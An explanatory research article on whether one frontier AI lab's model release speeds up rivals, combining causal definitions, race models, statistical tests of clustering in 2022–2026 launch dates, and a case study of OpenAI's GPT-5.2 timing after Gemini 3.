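# Measuring How Rival Labs Respond to Frontier AI Releases

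## What it means for one lab's release to speed up another

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. These labs often release new models within weeks of one another, and commentators commonly describe this as a race. Data can partly answer whether a strong model from one lab causes the others to move faster than they otherwise would have.

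How much one lab's release speeds up another matters a good deal for Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 to build AI with more attention to its risks. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can move its competitors toward better safety practice, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A former employee, Zarkesh (2026), writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic once meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, but came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh left partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. The objection that Anthropic's strategy accelerates the field is much weaker if releases barely affect rivals, but if they speed rivals up by many months, the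 safety gains have to be large enough to make up for that.

### From research to release

A model goes through several stages before release. Researchers first try out methods on small models. The lab then pretrains a large one by running a network over enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters until it predicts that data well. Next comes post-training, which consists of further rounds of training that teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Staff test the result and often start using it themselves. Release is the date the model becomes available to the public.

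Frontier language models take a long time to train. The research group Epoch AI found that their training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it sees economic reasons to keep training runs to about nine months or less. So a lab that responds to a competitor's launch within a week or two is almost certainly releasing a model it already had. It may have time for some extra post-training, but hardly enough to train a new large model.

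The time between the end of training and release varies a lot, and some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. It adds that staff apparently used GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic, before those models launched. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026).

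*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes internally deployed models from unreleased ones. An internally deployed model does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or evaluating other models, and customers may also be using it. An unreleased model is one the public cannot use. Unreleased models make a lab's progress hard to date because outsiders have difficulty assessing what the most advanced of them can do.

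### Launches, capabilities and inputs

One lab's release can "speed up" a rival in three senses. In launch acceleration, the rival's model reaches the public earlier than it would have without the release. In capability acceleration, the rival reaches a given level of capability earlier, whether or not the public sees it. In the third sense, the rival only puts more staff, computing power, or money into the work. People who worry about a race mostly worry about capability, but most of the available data concern launches.

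Take one rival and one of its models. Let T₁ be the date on which the rival launches it, given that the first lab made its release, and let T₀ be the date on which the rival would have launched it had there been no such release. The causal effect on the launch is

T₀ − T₁,

a number of days, positive if the release brought the launch forward. Writing C₀ and C₁ for the dates on which the rival reaches that model's level of capability, the effect on capability is C₀ − C₁. Nobody can observe both halves of either subtraction. Once the first lab has released its model, the world in which it did not is gone, and with it T₀. That missing date is the counterfactual, and an analyst has to estimate it from something else: the rival's usual schedule, say, or a leaked plan.

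Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 November and plans to launch it on 22 December. In mid-November a competitor releases an unexpectedly strong model, and the lab launches on 11 December instead. If the lab would otherwise have kept to its plan, the competitor's release brought the launch forward by 11 days. The lab did not gain the capability any sooner, because it had the finished model on 1 November either way. Only the wait between finishing and launching the model changed, from 51 days to 40.

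Even the 11-day figure assumes that the lab would otherwise have kept to its planned date, and software launches slip. If this one would have slipped to 5 January, the true effect would be 25 days. If the lab would have moved it up to 15 December anyway to avoid the holidays, the effect would be 4 days. (The nearest real case is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI reportedly brought forward after Google released Gemini 3.) The rush may also speed up or delay the next model. Revenue arrives a little sooner and can pay for chips, but the engineers who hurried the product out were not working on its successor.

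A release can also slow a rival down. The rival may hold back a model that would now compare badly, or give up on a contest it seems to be losing. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled how falling behind in a patent race discourages competitors.

Extra inputs, for their part, convert into earlier capability at a poor rate, at least in the model of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab in this model divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so whatever one use gains the others lose. The calibration concerns a stretch of progress from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If x is the percentage of computing power in capability research and M the number of months the stretch takes, Gan's formula reduces to

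2^(M/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

This gives 18 months at x = 50 and 22.1 months at x = 25. Doubling the share of computing power in research therefore saves about four months out of 22, and at the 50 percent mark one more percentage point saves 0.11 months, or roughly three days. The savings are this small because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability, and that the lab's total computing power doubles every six months regardless, so a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips. These figures are for a scenario, not an actual lab. But wherever returns to research spending diminish in this way, a visible surge in effort may change the dates only slightly.

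### Four ways a release could act on rivals

The most familiar reason one lab's release speeds up another is fear of losing customers. A lab whose product now looks second-best could lose subscribers and contracts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes the resulting pressure on the lab to respond quickly with its own release, often by cutting planned safety evaluations short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also blames commercial incentives for spurring a race to the bottom.

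There is much more theory than evidence on whether one lab's release speeds up another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which describes direct empirical evidence as limited, had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race and found that being behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. Individuals in a simplified game are quite different from a company with a board, a budget and a half-tested model. Still, if fear of falling behind does influence labs' decisions, it should show first in launch dates and prices, which a company can change within days.

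A release also shows that something is feasible. Before it, a rival's researchers may disagree about whether an approach works at scale and split their computing power among several approaches. Once they know that somebody got it to work, they can drop some of the alternatives, even if no customer has switched. The gain would be in capability and would appear months later, because the rival still has to find the method and train a model with it. Its size depends on what the rival already knew. Researchers change employers and read the same papers, so a launch sometimes confirms what competitors had already concluded on their own.

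A public release also gives rivals the access they need to copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave this as a reason for labs to withhold their large base models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Copying mainly helps labs that are behind, since it cannot take a lab far past the model it copies.

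A release's effect on incentives is less obvious. In the extreme case that Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, and the labs slow down because none can get ahead and each bears in full the danger its research adds to. Real releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep part of their research private.

The last route is through investors, who may value the whole industry more highly after one lab releases a strong model. That lab's competitors can then raise money on better terms. They still have to spend the money on chips, data centres and hiring before it improves their models, so the effect could take a year or more to appear and would by then be very hard to trace to any single launch. A release could also make it harder for competitors to raise money, if investors decide that one lab has won.

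A common cause, such as a new generation of chips, can also speed up several labs at once without any of these routes being involved.

### What outsiders can observe

A release first affects what rivals and their investors believe, then the rivals' inputs, then their capabilities, and finally what they sell. Outsiders have data on four things in this chain.

| Signal | Link in the chain | What it leaves open |
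|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | The last step, when a model reaches the public | When the lab finished the model |
| Asset prices | Investors' beliefs about profits or the pace of AI | Whether any lab changed what it was doing |
| Product prices | Competition for customers among models on sale | Whether research sped up, or computing just got cheaper |
| Staffing | Inputs | Which work lost the people, and whether results came sooner |

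None of these gives the date on which a rival reached a level of capability.

Share prices can rise after a release even if it doesn't speed up rival labs. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the shares of companies with high and low exposure to AI around 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over periods as short as the release day and the day after. The more exposed companies did better, and the effect was stronger than around 36 releases by other developers. Investors apparently see a frontier release as good news for companies tied to AI. That is compatible with the fundraising route, but prices would also rise if investors expected more sales from plans already in place.

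All four signals are limited because the public sees releases, not internal capability. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally models the lag between the two. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a constant speed g within that range. A firm is pacing if it develops at speed g and racing if it develops at speed one. An internal model becomes public only after a fixed lag L, so at date t each firm knows its rival's capability as it stood at t − L.

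Suppose both firms pace until one secretly starts to race. If its rival takes time L to notice, the gap between them by then is L × (1 − g). With an illustrative lag of six months and g of one half, the gap is three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the leader, so the gap stays. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag when the risk of disaster is low, can sustain it only if L is below some threshold when the risk is in a middle range, and can sustain it at every lag when the risk is high enough. The lag is an assumption of their model, and they do not estimate its length.

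In this setting, a release can speed up a rival, because the rival learns from it that the other firm has stopped holding back. But at every lag, the model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race from the start. A release changes nothing there, since the rival is already at full speed. A researcher who finds an effect of zero therefore can't tell from that alone whether labs are ignoring each other or all racing as fast as they can.

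Labs decide how long to wait before releasing a capability, so a product can launch early even if the capability did not arrive early. The hypothetical December launch moved only because the lab shortened its wait. If L were fixed, a product launched 11 days early would imply a capability that arrived 11 days early.

These waits between training and release are long compared with the gaps between labs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With waits of four or six months, labs may release their models in a different order than they built them.

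A partial remedy is to time when labs reach a given level of capability instead of when they launch models. Epoch AI does this with an aggregate capability index. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The same method could measure how long rivals take to match a new model's score. This would screen out launches that add little, but it would not remove the lag before release, because outsiders can usually score a model only once it is out.

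The lag may also grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models to themselves, and a fifth expected public deployment. Interviewees also named pressures toward openness, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

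## Thirty-one launches, 2022 to 2025: do release dates cluster?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Five days later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.1, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. Weeks like this are a large part of why people believe that labs respond to each other's launches. If labs do respond, and do so quickly, launches should cluster more tightly than they would by chance.

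Testing whether release dates cluster requires a list of launches compiled for another purpose, so that the dates weren't picked for being close together. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compiled one to study bond yields in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* It has 31 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. They chose the four labs that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between pairs of models. For each lab, they included major updates to its flagship series and took the dates from the lab's own website where possible.

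| Date | Lab | Model | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | – |
| 6 Feb 2023 | Google | Bard | 68 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 36 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0 |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | 119 |
| 3 Nov 2023 | xAI | Grok 1 | 115 |
| 21 Nov 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 18 |
| 6 Dec 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Nano | 15 |
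| 15 Feb 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71 |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | 18 |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 70 |
| 15 May 2024 | xAI | Grok 1.5 | 2 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 |
| 13 Aug 2024 | xAI | Grok 2 | 54 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 30 |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 |
| 31 Jan 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini | 1 |
| 17 Feb 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 17 |
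| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 |
| 27 Feb 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 3 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 | 26 |
| 14 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4 | 38 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 48 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 27 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| 12 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 44 |
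| 17 Nov 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 | 5 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 23 |

GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates: one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

### Why near-coincidences are common

In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people make 253 pairs and any of them could match. Most people guess far lower because they think of the chance that somebody shares *their* birthday.

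Sixteen releases make 120 pairs, any of which could fall close together by chance. If the 16 releases fell on random days of the year, there would be a 28 percent chance that at least two shared a day, about a 64 percent chance that at least two fell on the same day or consecutive days, and a more than 99 percent chance that at least two fell within a week of each other. A single pair of launches a day apart is therefore hardly evidence of anything.

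The number of near-coincidences also rises much faster than the number of launches. Seven random dates in a year, as in 2024, would produce on average about 0.8 gaps of a week or less between neighbouring dates. Sixteen, as in 2025, would produce about 4. The expected number of these short gaps therefore rose fivefold while launches slightly more than doubled. The labs would have seemed to start timing their releases to follow one another's, even if none of them had changed its behaviour.

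### Counting the short gaps of 2025

Andrews and Farboodi do not test whether launches cluster. The calculations that follow are new, and take from them only the dates.

The sixteen dates of 2025 have fifteen gaps between them, and six of those gaps are seven days or less. To see how many chance alone would produce, scatter n dates at random over a year and take a fraction x of the year. The wait from 1 January to the earliest date exceeds x only if all n dates miss that opening stretch, which happens with probability

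(1 − x)ⁿ.

By symmetry, the gap between any two neighbouring dates follows the same rule. For a week, x is 7/365, or 0.0192. With n = 16, a gap has a 0.734 chance of being longer than a week, and so a 0.266 chance of being a week or less. The expected number of gaps of a week or less among the fifteen is 15 × 0.266, or about 4.0.

Six short gaps is not many more than the four expected if launches were random. If the fifteen gaps were independent, the chance of six or more short ones would be 0.19. They are not quite independent, because they all have to fit into one year. Allowing for that, random launches would produce at least six short gaps in about 17% of years.

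A lab is not its own rival, though, so perhaps only gaps between releases from different labs should count. In 2025 OpenAI had six of the releases, Anthropic four, and Google and xAI three each. If the labs' names were shuffled over the dates, consecutive releases would come from different labs 77.5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected number of short gaps between different labs to about 3.1. All six of the actual short gaps were between different labs. The chance of six or more is then 0.07 if the gaps are independent, or slightly under 0.06 with the correction.

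That result looks much more suggestive, but part of the improvement is spurious. None of the fifteen neighbouring pairs in 2025 came from the same lab, whereas shuffling the lab names would produce three or four such pairs. Labs seldom launch two flagship models in quick succession, because the second would draw attention away from the first. Launches therefore alternate between labs more than they would if the names were shuffled, which produces extra neighbours from different labs even if no lab is responding to a rival.

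### What it would look like if labs ignored each other

Whether the six short gaps in 2025 are surprising depends on the null model, which describes how launches would fall if labs ignored each other. The simplest null model scatters launches at random, so a lab is equally likely to launch on any day, regardless of what it launched the month before.

Researchers often apply this null model using placebo dates. They draw fake event dates at random, repeat the calculation on them, and see how often the fake dates give a result as large as the real ones. Andrews and Farboodi do this 5,000 times for bond yields, drawing random trading days within each calendar year. They keep the actual number of events in each year so that the rise in releases doesn't distort the comparison. The same method would test for clustering by repeatedly drawing sixteen random days in 2025 and counting the short gaps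 between them.

Placebo dates drawn this way cannot also be used to test whether labs respond to each other. As Andrews and Farboodi point out, their permutation test assumes that releases are independent, which rules out the possibility that one lab's release leads others to hurry theirs. To avoid relying on that assumption for their main question, they add a test that shifts the yields and leaves the release dates alone. But for the question of whether labs respond to each other, the assumption itself is in dispute. They also checked for calendar patterns and found only two Friday releases among the thirty dates, with no statistically significant departure from an even spread over the days of the week. That result is little help in determining whether a launch by OpenAI changes the timing of one by Google.

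A better null model preserves the spacing between each lab's releases. It shifts all six of OpenAI's 2025 dates by the same random number of days, wrapping any that run past 31 December round to January, and does the same for the other three labs with a different random shift for each. This removes any connection between the labs' calendars but keeps each lab's spacing, except where the dates wrap at the new year. The measure of clustering is the number of pairs of releases from different labs that fall within seven days of each other, whether or not another release falls between them.

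In 2025, seven pairs of launches from different labs fell within seven days of each other. There are 93 pairs from different labs in total, and a random shift puts any one of them within seven days with probability 15/365, which gives an expected count of 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The chance of seven or more is roughly 0.06. This null model allows for labs spacing out their own launches, and the result still leans towards clustering. But it depends heavily on one week, when the launches of GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro produced three of the seven pairs.

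Shifting the calendars freely also has a weakness, because it removes seasonal patterns along with any response to rivals. If several labs avoid late December or aim for the same conference, their launches will cluster even though no lab is reacting to another. Limiting each shift to a few weeks either way would preserve most of the seasonal pattern and still break up day-to-day coordination. With three to six launches per lab, though, there would be few short-range rearrangements to compare.

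Several Chinese labs released models around Lunar New Year in February 2026, and a holiday when many people are online is reason enough for them to pick the same fortnight. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead infers that labs coordinate implicitly, because each knows its competitors will release in the same window. It cites Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5, and adds that several Western models followed in quick succession, naming Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI dates the Claude and GPT models to 5 February, before GLM-5 on the 11th and Qwen 3.5 on the 16th. Only the Gemini model came afterwards. The holiday does not explain why the other two American models launched on the same day.

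### Which models count, and on what date

Andrews and Farboodi's choices were reasonable, but other researchers have made different ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* leaves xAI out of its frontier group and adds Meta and DeepSeek. It also includes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which are missing from Andrews and Farboodi's list, and dates Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024 instead of 30 January 2025. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers eight labs and 47 models, and uses the announcement date where the lab's website gives one.

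Such small changes greatly change the result for 2025. The probabilities below all assume that the gaps are independent, so when the count is above average, they slightly overstate how often chance would match it.

| Choice | Dates in 2025 | Short gaps | Expected by chance | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi's list, gaps up to 7 days | 16 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.19 |
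| Same list, gaps up to 6 days | 16 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| Same list, gaps up to 14 days | 16 | 6 | 7.0 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 moved to December 2024 | 15 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 added | 18 | 8 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| Frontier list from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* | 16 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.37 |

The two-week row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that labs respond quickly. Widening the window from seven days to fourteen adds no short gaps, while chance would add three. Any bunching in 2025 happened within a week, so it can only have involved models the labs already had. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI reportedly brought forward after Gemini 3, came 23 days after it and isn't counted in any row, so a test for short gaps can miss a real response that takes three weeks.

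A release date depends partly on what counts as a release. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. xAI showed Grok 3 on a livestream on 17 February 2025 but dated its written post the 19th, and using the later date would still leave six short gaps. In other cases the dates are months apart. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 for o3 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later, for the version people could use. The earlier date suits a study of when rivals learned what was possible, and the later one is right for a study of when customers could switch.

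Public release dates can also vary by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached European users of its web app 71 days late, but European developers got access through the API, the interface for building software on a model, on the same day as Americans. GovAI attributes most of the delays to regulation, chiefly data protection. Using the European web app date would therefore put that launch more than two months later for reasons unrelated to rival labs. American dates are the sensible default because all four labs are American, but the list should use one type of product and one country throughout.

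The growth in releases also matters, accounting for about a quarter of the apparent excess of short gaps. The data contain seven gaps of a week or less. If all thirty dates were placed at random across the three years, the expected number would be 4.7. Placing them at random within each year, which gives the busy 2025 its own higher rate, raises the expected number to 5.3.

The first half of 2026 gives a rough check. Epoch AI's data up to mid-June contain eleven comparable models from the same four labs, leaving out the small versions and the more expensive "Pro" ones. They are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both 5 February), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April), Grok 4.3 Beta (17 April), GPT-5.5 (23 April), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) and Claude Fable 5 (9 June). Three of the nine gaps between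 these ten dates are a week or less, against 3.1 expected if the dates were scattered at random over the same period. Without the two mid-sized models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, there are two short gaps against an expected 2.0. The pair on 5 February looks remarkable on its own, but the bunching of 2025 did not recur in these months.

### Models in which one launch raises the chance of the next

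Counting short gaps ignores which lab launched first, how long the rival had gone without a launch, and everything that happens after day seven. Two families of statistical models use more of the information in the release calendar.

A hazard model describes the chance that something happens on a given day, given that it has not happened yet. For a lab, that chance would depend on the time since its own last release and on whether a rival has released something lately. In symbols,

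h(t) = h₀(s) × e^(βR),

where s is the number of days since the lab's last launch, h₀ is its usual chance of launching at that point in its cycle, and R is 1 during, say, the thirty days after a rival's launch and 0 otherwise. If β came out at 0.7, a rival's release would double the daily chance of a launch. If it came out negative, labs would be holding back to avoid comparison. Because the model knows where each lab is in its cycle, it can tell a launch that was due anyway from one that came early.

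Marketing researchers have used this approach to study drugs. *Competitive response to radical product innovations* estimates a hazard model of how competitors in the US pharmaceutical industry responded to radical new products between 1997 and 2001. The model includes a "shared frailty", an unobserved factor that makes every response within a group more or less likely, which is one way to allow for a common cause. The study also argues that firms respond differently to radical innovations than to incremental ones. If that carries over to AI, a list that gives GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 the same weight will obscure how rivals responded to each.

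The other family is the self-exciting or Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) defines it by a background rate plus an "excitation function" that governs how each past event affects the rate of future ones. In the most common version the boost fades exponentially:

λ(t) = λ₀ + α Σ e^(−δ(t − tᵢ)).

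Here λ(t) is the rate of launches at time t, λ₀ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier launches tᵢ. Each launch raises the rate by α, and that increase decays at rate δ. Suppose the background rate is 0.04 launches a day, or one every 25 days, α is also 0.04, and δ is 0.1. A launch then immediately doubles the rate from its background level, and half of the increase is gone after about a week. Each launch triggers α/δ = 0.4 further launches on average, and these can trigger others, so the industry launches a model about every 15 days on average.

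Measuring which labs respond to which requires a separate α for every ordered pair of labs, including each lab paired with itself. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) applies this kind of model to AI patent publications in eight technology classes, where a publication in one class can raise the rate in another. Four labs would require sixteen values of α, four background rates and at least one decay rate, and 31 launches are too few to estimate these 21 or more numbers reliably.

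Even the simplest version, with one α for the whole industry, probably needs more data than thirty-one launches provide. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, which used records of pain in people with sickle cell disease. They simulated ten series of thirty events from a Hawkes process and ten from a Poisson process, in which events don't affect one another. They fitted both models to every series and compared them using a standard score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Single series tended to be inconclusive, even though, with the parameter values they used, earlier events triggered more than half of all events in the Hawkes process. In a separate simulation, short series often favoured the Poisson model even when events did trigger one another.

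The launch record has thirty-one events, so a researcher who fitted a Hawkes process to it would face the same problem as with a thirty-event series. Finding no excitation would reveal very little, because the method would often give that result even if more than half of launches were responses to other launches. Utkarsh and colleagues solved this by pooling ten similar series, which let them detect excitation when it was present and rule it out when it was absent. Pooling is easy with patients, but there is only one frontier AI industry, and combining its launches with those of phones or game consoles would require assuming that those firms respond to rivals in the same way.

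A longer record would fix the shortage of data, but the background rate is less likely to have stayed constant over a longer period. In a model that assumes a constant background, a busy spell will look like mutual influence. *Short-term Temporal Dependency Detection under Heterogeneous Event Dynamic with Hawkes Processes* (2023) demonstrates this error on simulated neurons. When two neurons receive the same fluctuating input, the standard model overestimates their effect on each other. A common cause such as new chips could inflate estimates of labs' influence on each other in the same way.

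A model can let the background rate vary with trend and season, but it must then estimate how much of each burst comes from the background. If the background is too flexible, it absorbs the responses we want to measure, and if it is too rigid, the bias returns. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) offers what its authors believe are the first guarantees for learning which processes excite which others when background rates and delays both change over time.

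More launches would help, but most of GovAI's 375 releases from four companies are minor versions, which a lab has little reason to rush out in response to a rival's flagship. Better data on each launch might help more than a longer list. If outsiders knew when each model finished training and when the lab had planned to release it, even thirty launches could show how often plans changed after a rival's release.

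### How long a model stays on top

Another way to measure the pace is to follow only the launches that set a record. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) highlighted a finding of this kind, based on the group's capability index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it. From then until June 2026, seventeen models led for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

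The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this. One is that GPT-4 was an outlier, and its long lead shows how much time rivals needed to match it. The other is that competition has since become much fiercer, so no lab can hold a comparable lead, although each new leader also improves on the last by less than early leaders did.

Both readings can be true, and neither requires labs to respond to each other. There were seventeen leaders in the 28 months after GPT-4 lost the top spot, or about fifty days each, so the seven-week median mostly reflects how often labs set records. Labs that release improvements in small, frequent steps will often take the lead from one another even if each follows its own schedule, while the same progress in a few large steps would produce long leads. A lab could shorten the average lead just by splitting one big release into three.

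The count of seventeen also includes models that replaced a leader from the same lab, as when o1 replaced o1-mini. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 times the record passed from one lab to another, even though its period extends to later and higher-scoring models. Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, including differences well within the margin of error. If it required a statistically significant improvement, several of the leads would last moderately longer.

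The 352 days do show that seeing what was possible did not let any rival match GPT-4 within a few months, however hard they tried to speed up. Rivals had a strong commercial reason to catch up from the day it came out.

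## GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3: a launch reported as brought forward

Outsiders rarely know a lab's release plans, so they cannot tell from release dates alone whether those plans changed. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception because reporters learned roughly when OpenAI had meant to launch it. This gives a vague estimate of when it would have come out if Google had not released Gemini 3.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the company's term for dropping lower-priority work to concentrate on one goal, in this case improving ChatGPT. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December, and TechRadar reported the same in *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini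 3 Pro and 10 days after the memo.

OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters on launch day that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. She said the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months", and other executives said test customers had been using it for several weeks. Executives also said it was incorrect to view the model as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

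### Where the two accounts conflict

The memo supports Simo's claim that the code red did not set the launch date. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman told staff in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. OpenAI had therefore chosen the launch week before the code red could affect anyone's work. But Altman sent the memo 13 days after Gemini 3 came out, and OpenAI could have brought the launch forward during that time, before declaring the code red. Simo and The Verge, which attributed the date to pressure from Google, could therefore both be right.

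The two accounts contradict each other only if OpenAI's executives meant that Gemini 3 had no influence on the date. They cited many months of work, which explains how OpenAI came to have the model but does little to explain why it launched on 11 December. A lab can spend a year on a model and still choose the launch day in response to a competitor. The executives also had a motive to play down any hurry, because OpenAI was facing lawsuits and criticism over rushing models to market. But the claim that the launch was brought forward comes from unnamed insiders, and OpenAI has not published its original schedule.

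Both accounts are consistent with the model having existed before the code red. Kahn concludes that it did from the customer tests, since any test longer than ten days must have started before 1 December. Only a test longer than 23 days would have started before Gemini 3, and "several weeks" could be more or less than that.

The training data also suggest that OpenAI began work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, noted that the model's knowledge ends at 31 August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI had evidently trained on a good deal of new data rather than just touching up GPT-5.1 for a quick reply, and it could hardly have done that in the 23 days between the two launches.

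| Account | Launch acceleration | Capability acceleration for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moved the launch up from later in December | 1 to 20 days, if it would otherwise have kept to the plan | Close to none, since the model existed already |
| Neither Gemini 3 nor the code red affected the date | None | None |
| The code red helped with the release but did not set the date | None | At most some improvement in the last ten days |

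The range of 1 to 20 days comes from the phrase "later in December", which covers every date from the 12th to the 31st. If OpenAI wanted to launch before Christmas Eve, it can have gained at most 12 days.

Bringing the launch forward by even these few days may have made GPT-5.2 slightly weaker at release. Some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that they could improve the model (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

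Gemini 3 could still have sped up OpenAI's later models. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that Google attributed part of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining, which surprised many people in the industry who thought pretraining could yield little further improvement. A lab that had given up on pretraining might have gone back to it. But OpenAI says it also improved pretraining for GPT-5.2, so it was probably already working on this when Gemini 3 came out. Any effect of the news would show only in models released well into 2026.

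### What the code red moved inside OpenAI

Altman delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to the Associated Press (2025). Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he also wanted an eight-week pause for side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The delays were expensive because OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping for revenue, and hoped to break even by 2030. That expense suggests OpenAI was doing more than trying to look busy.

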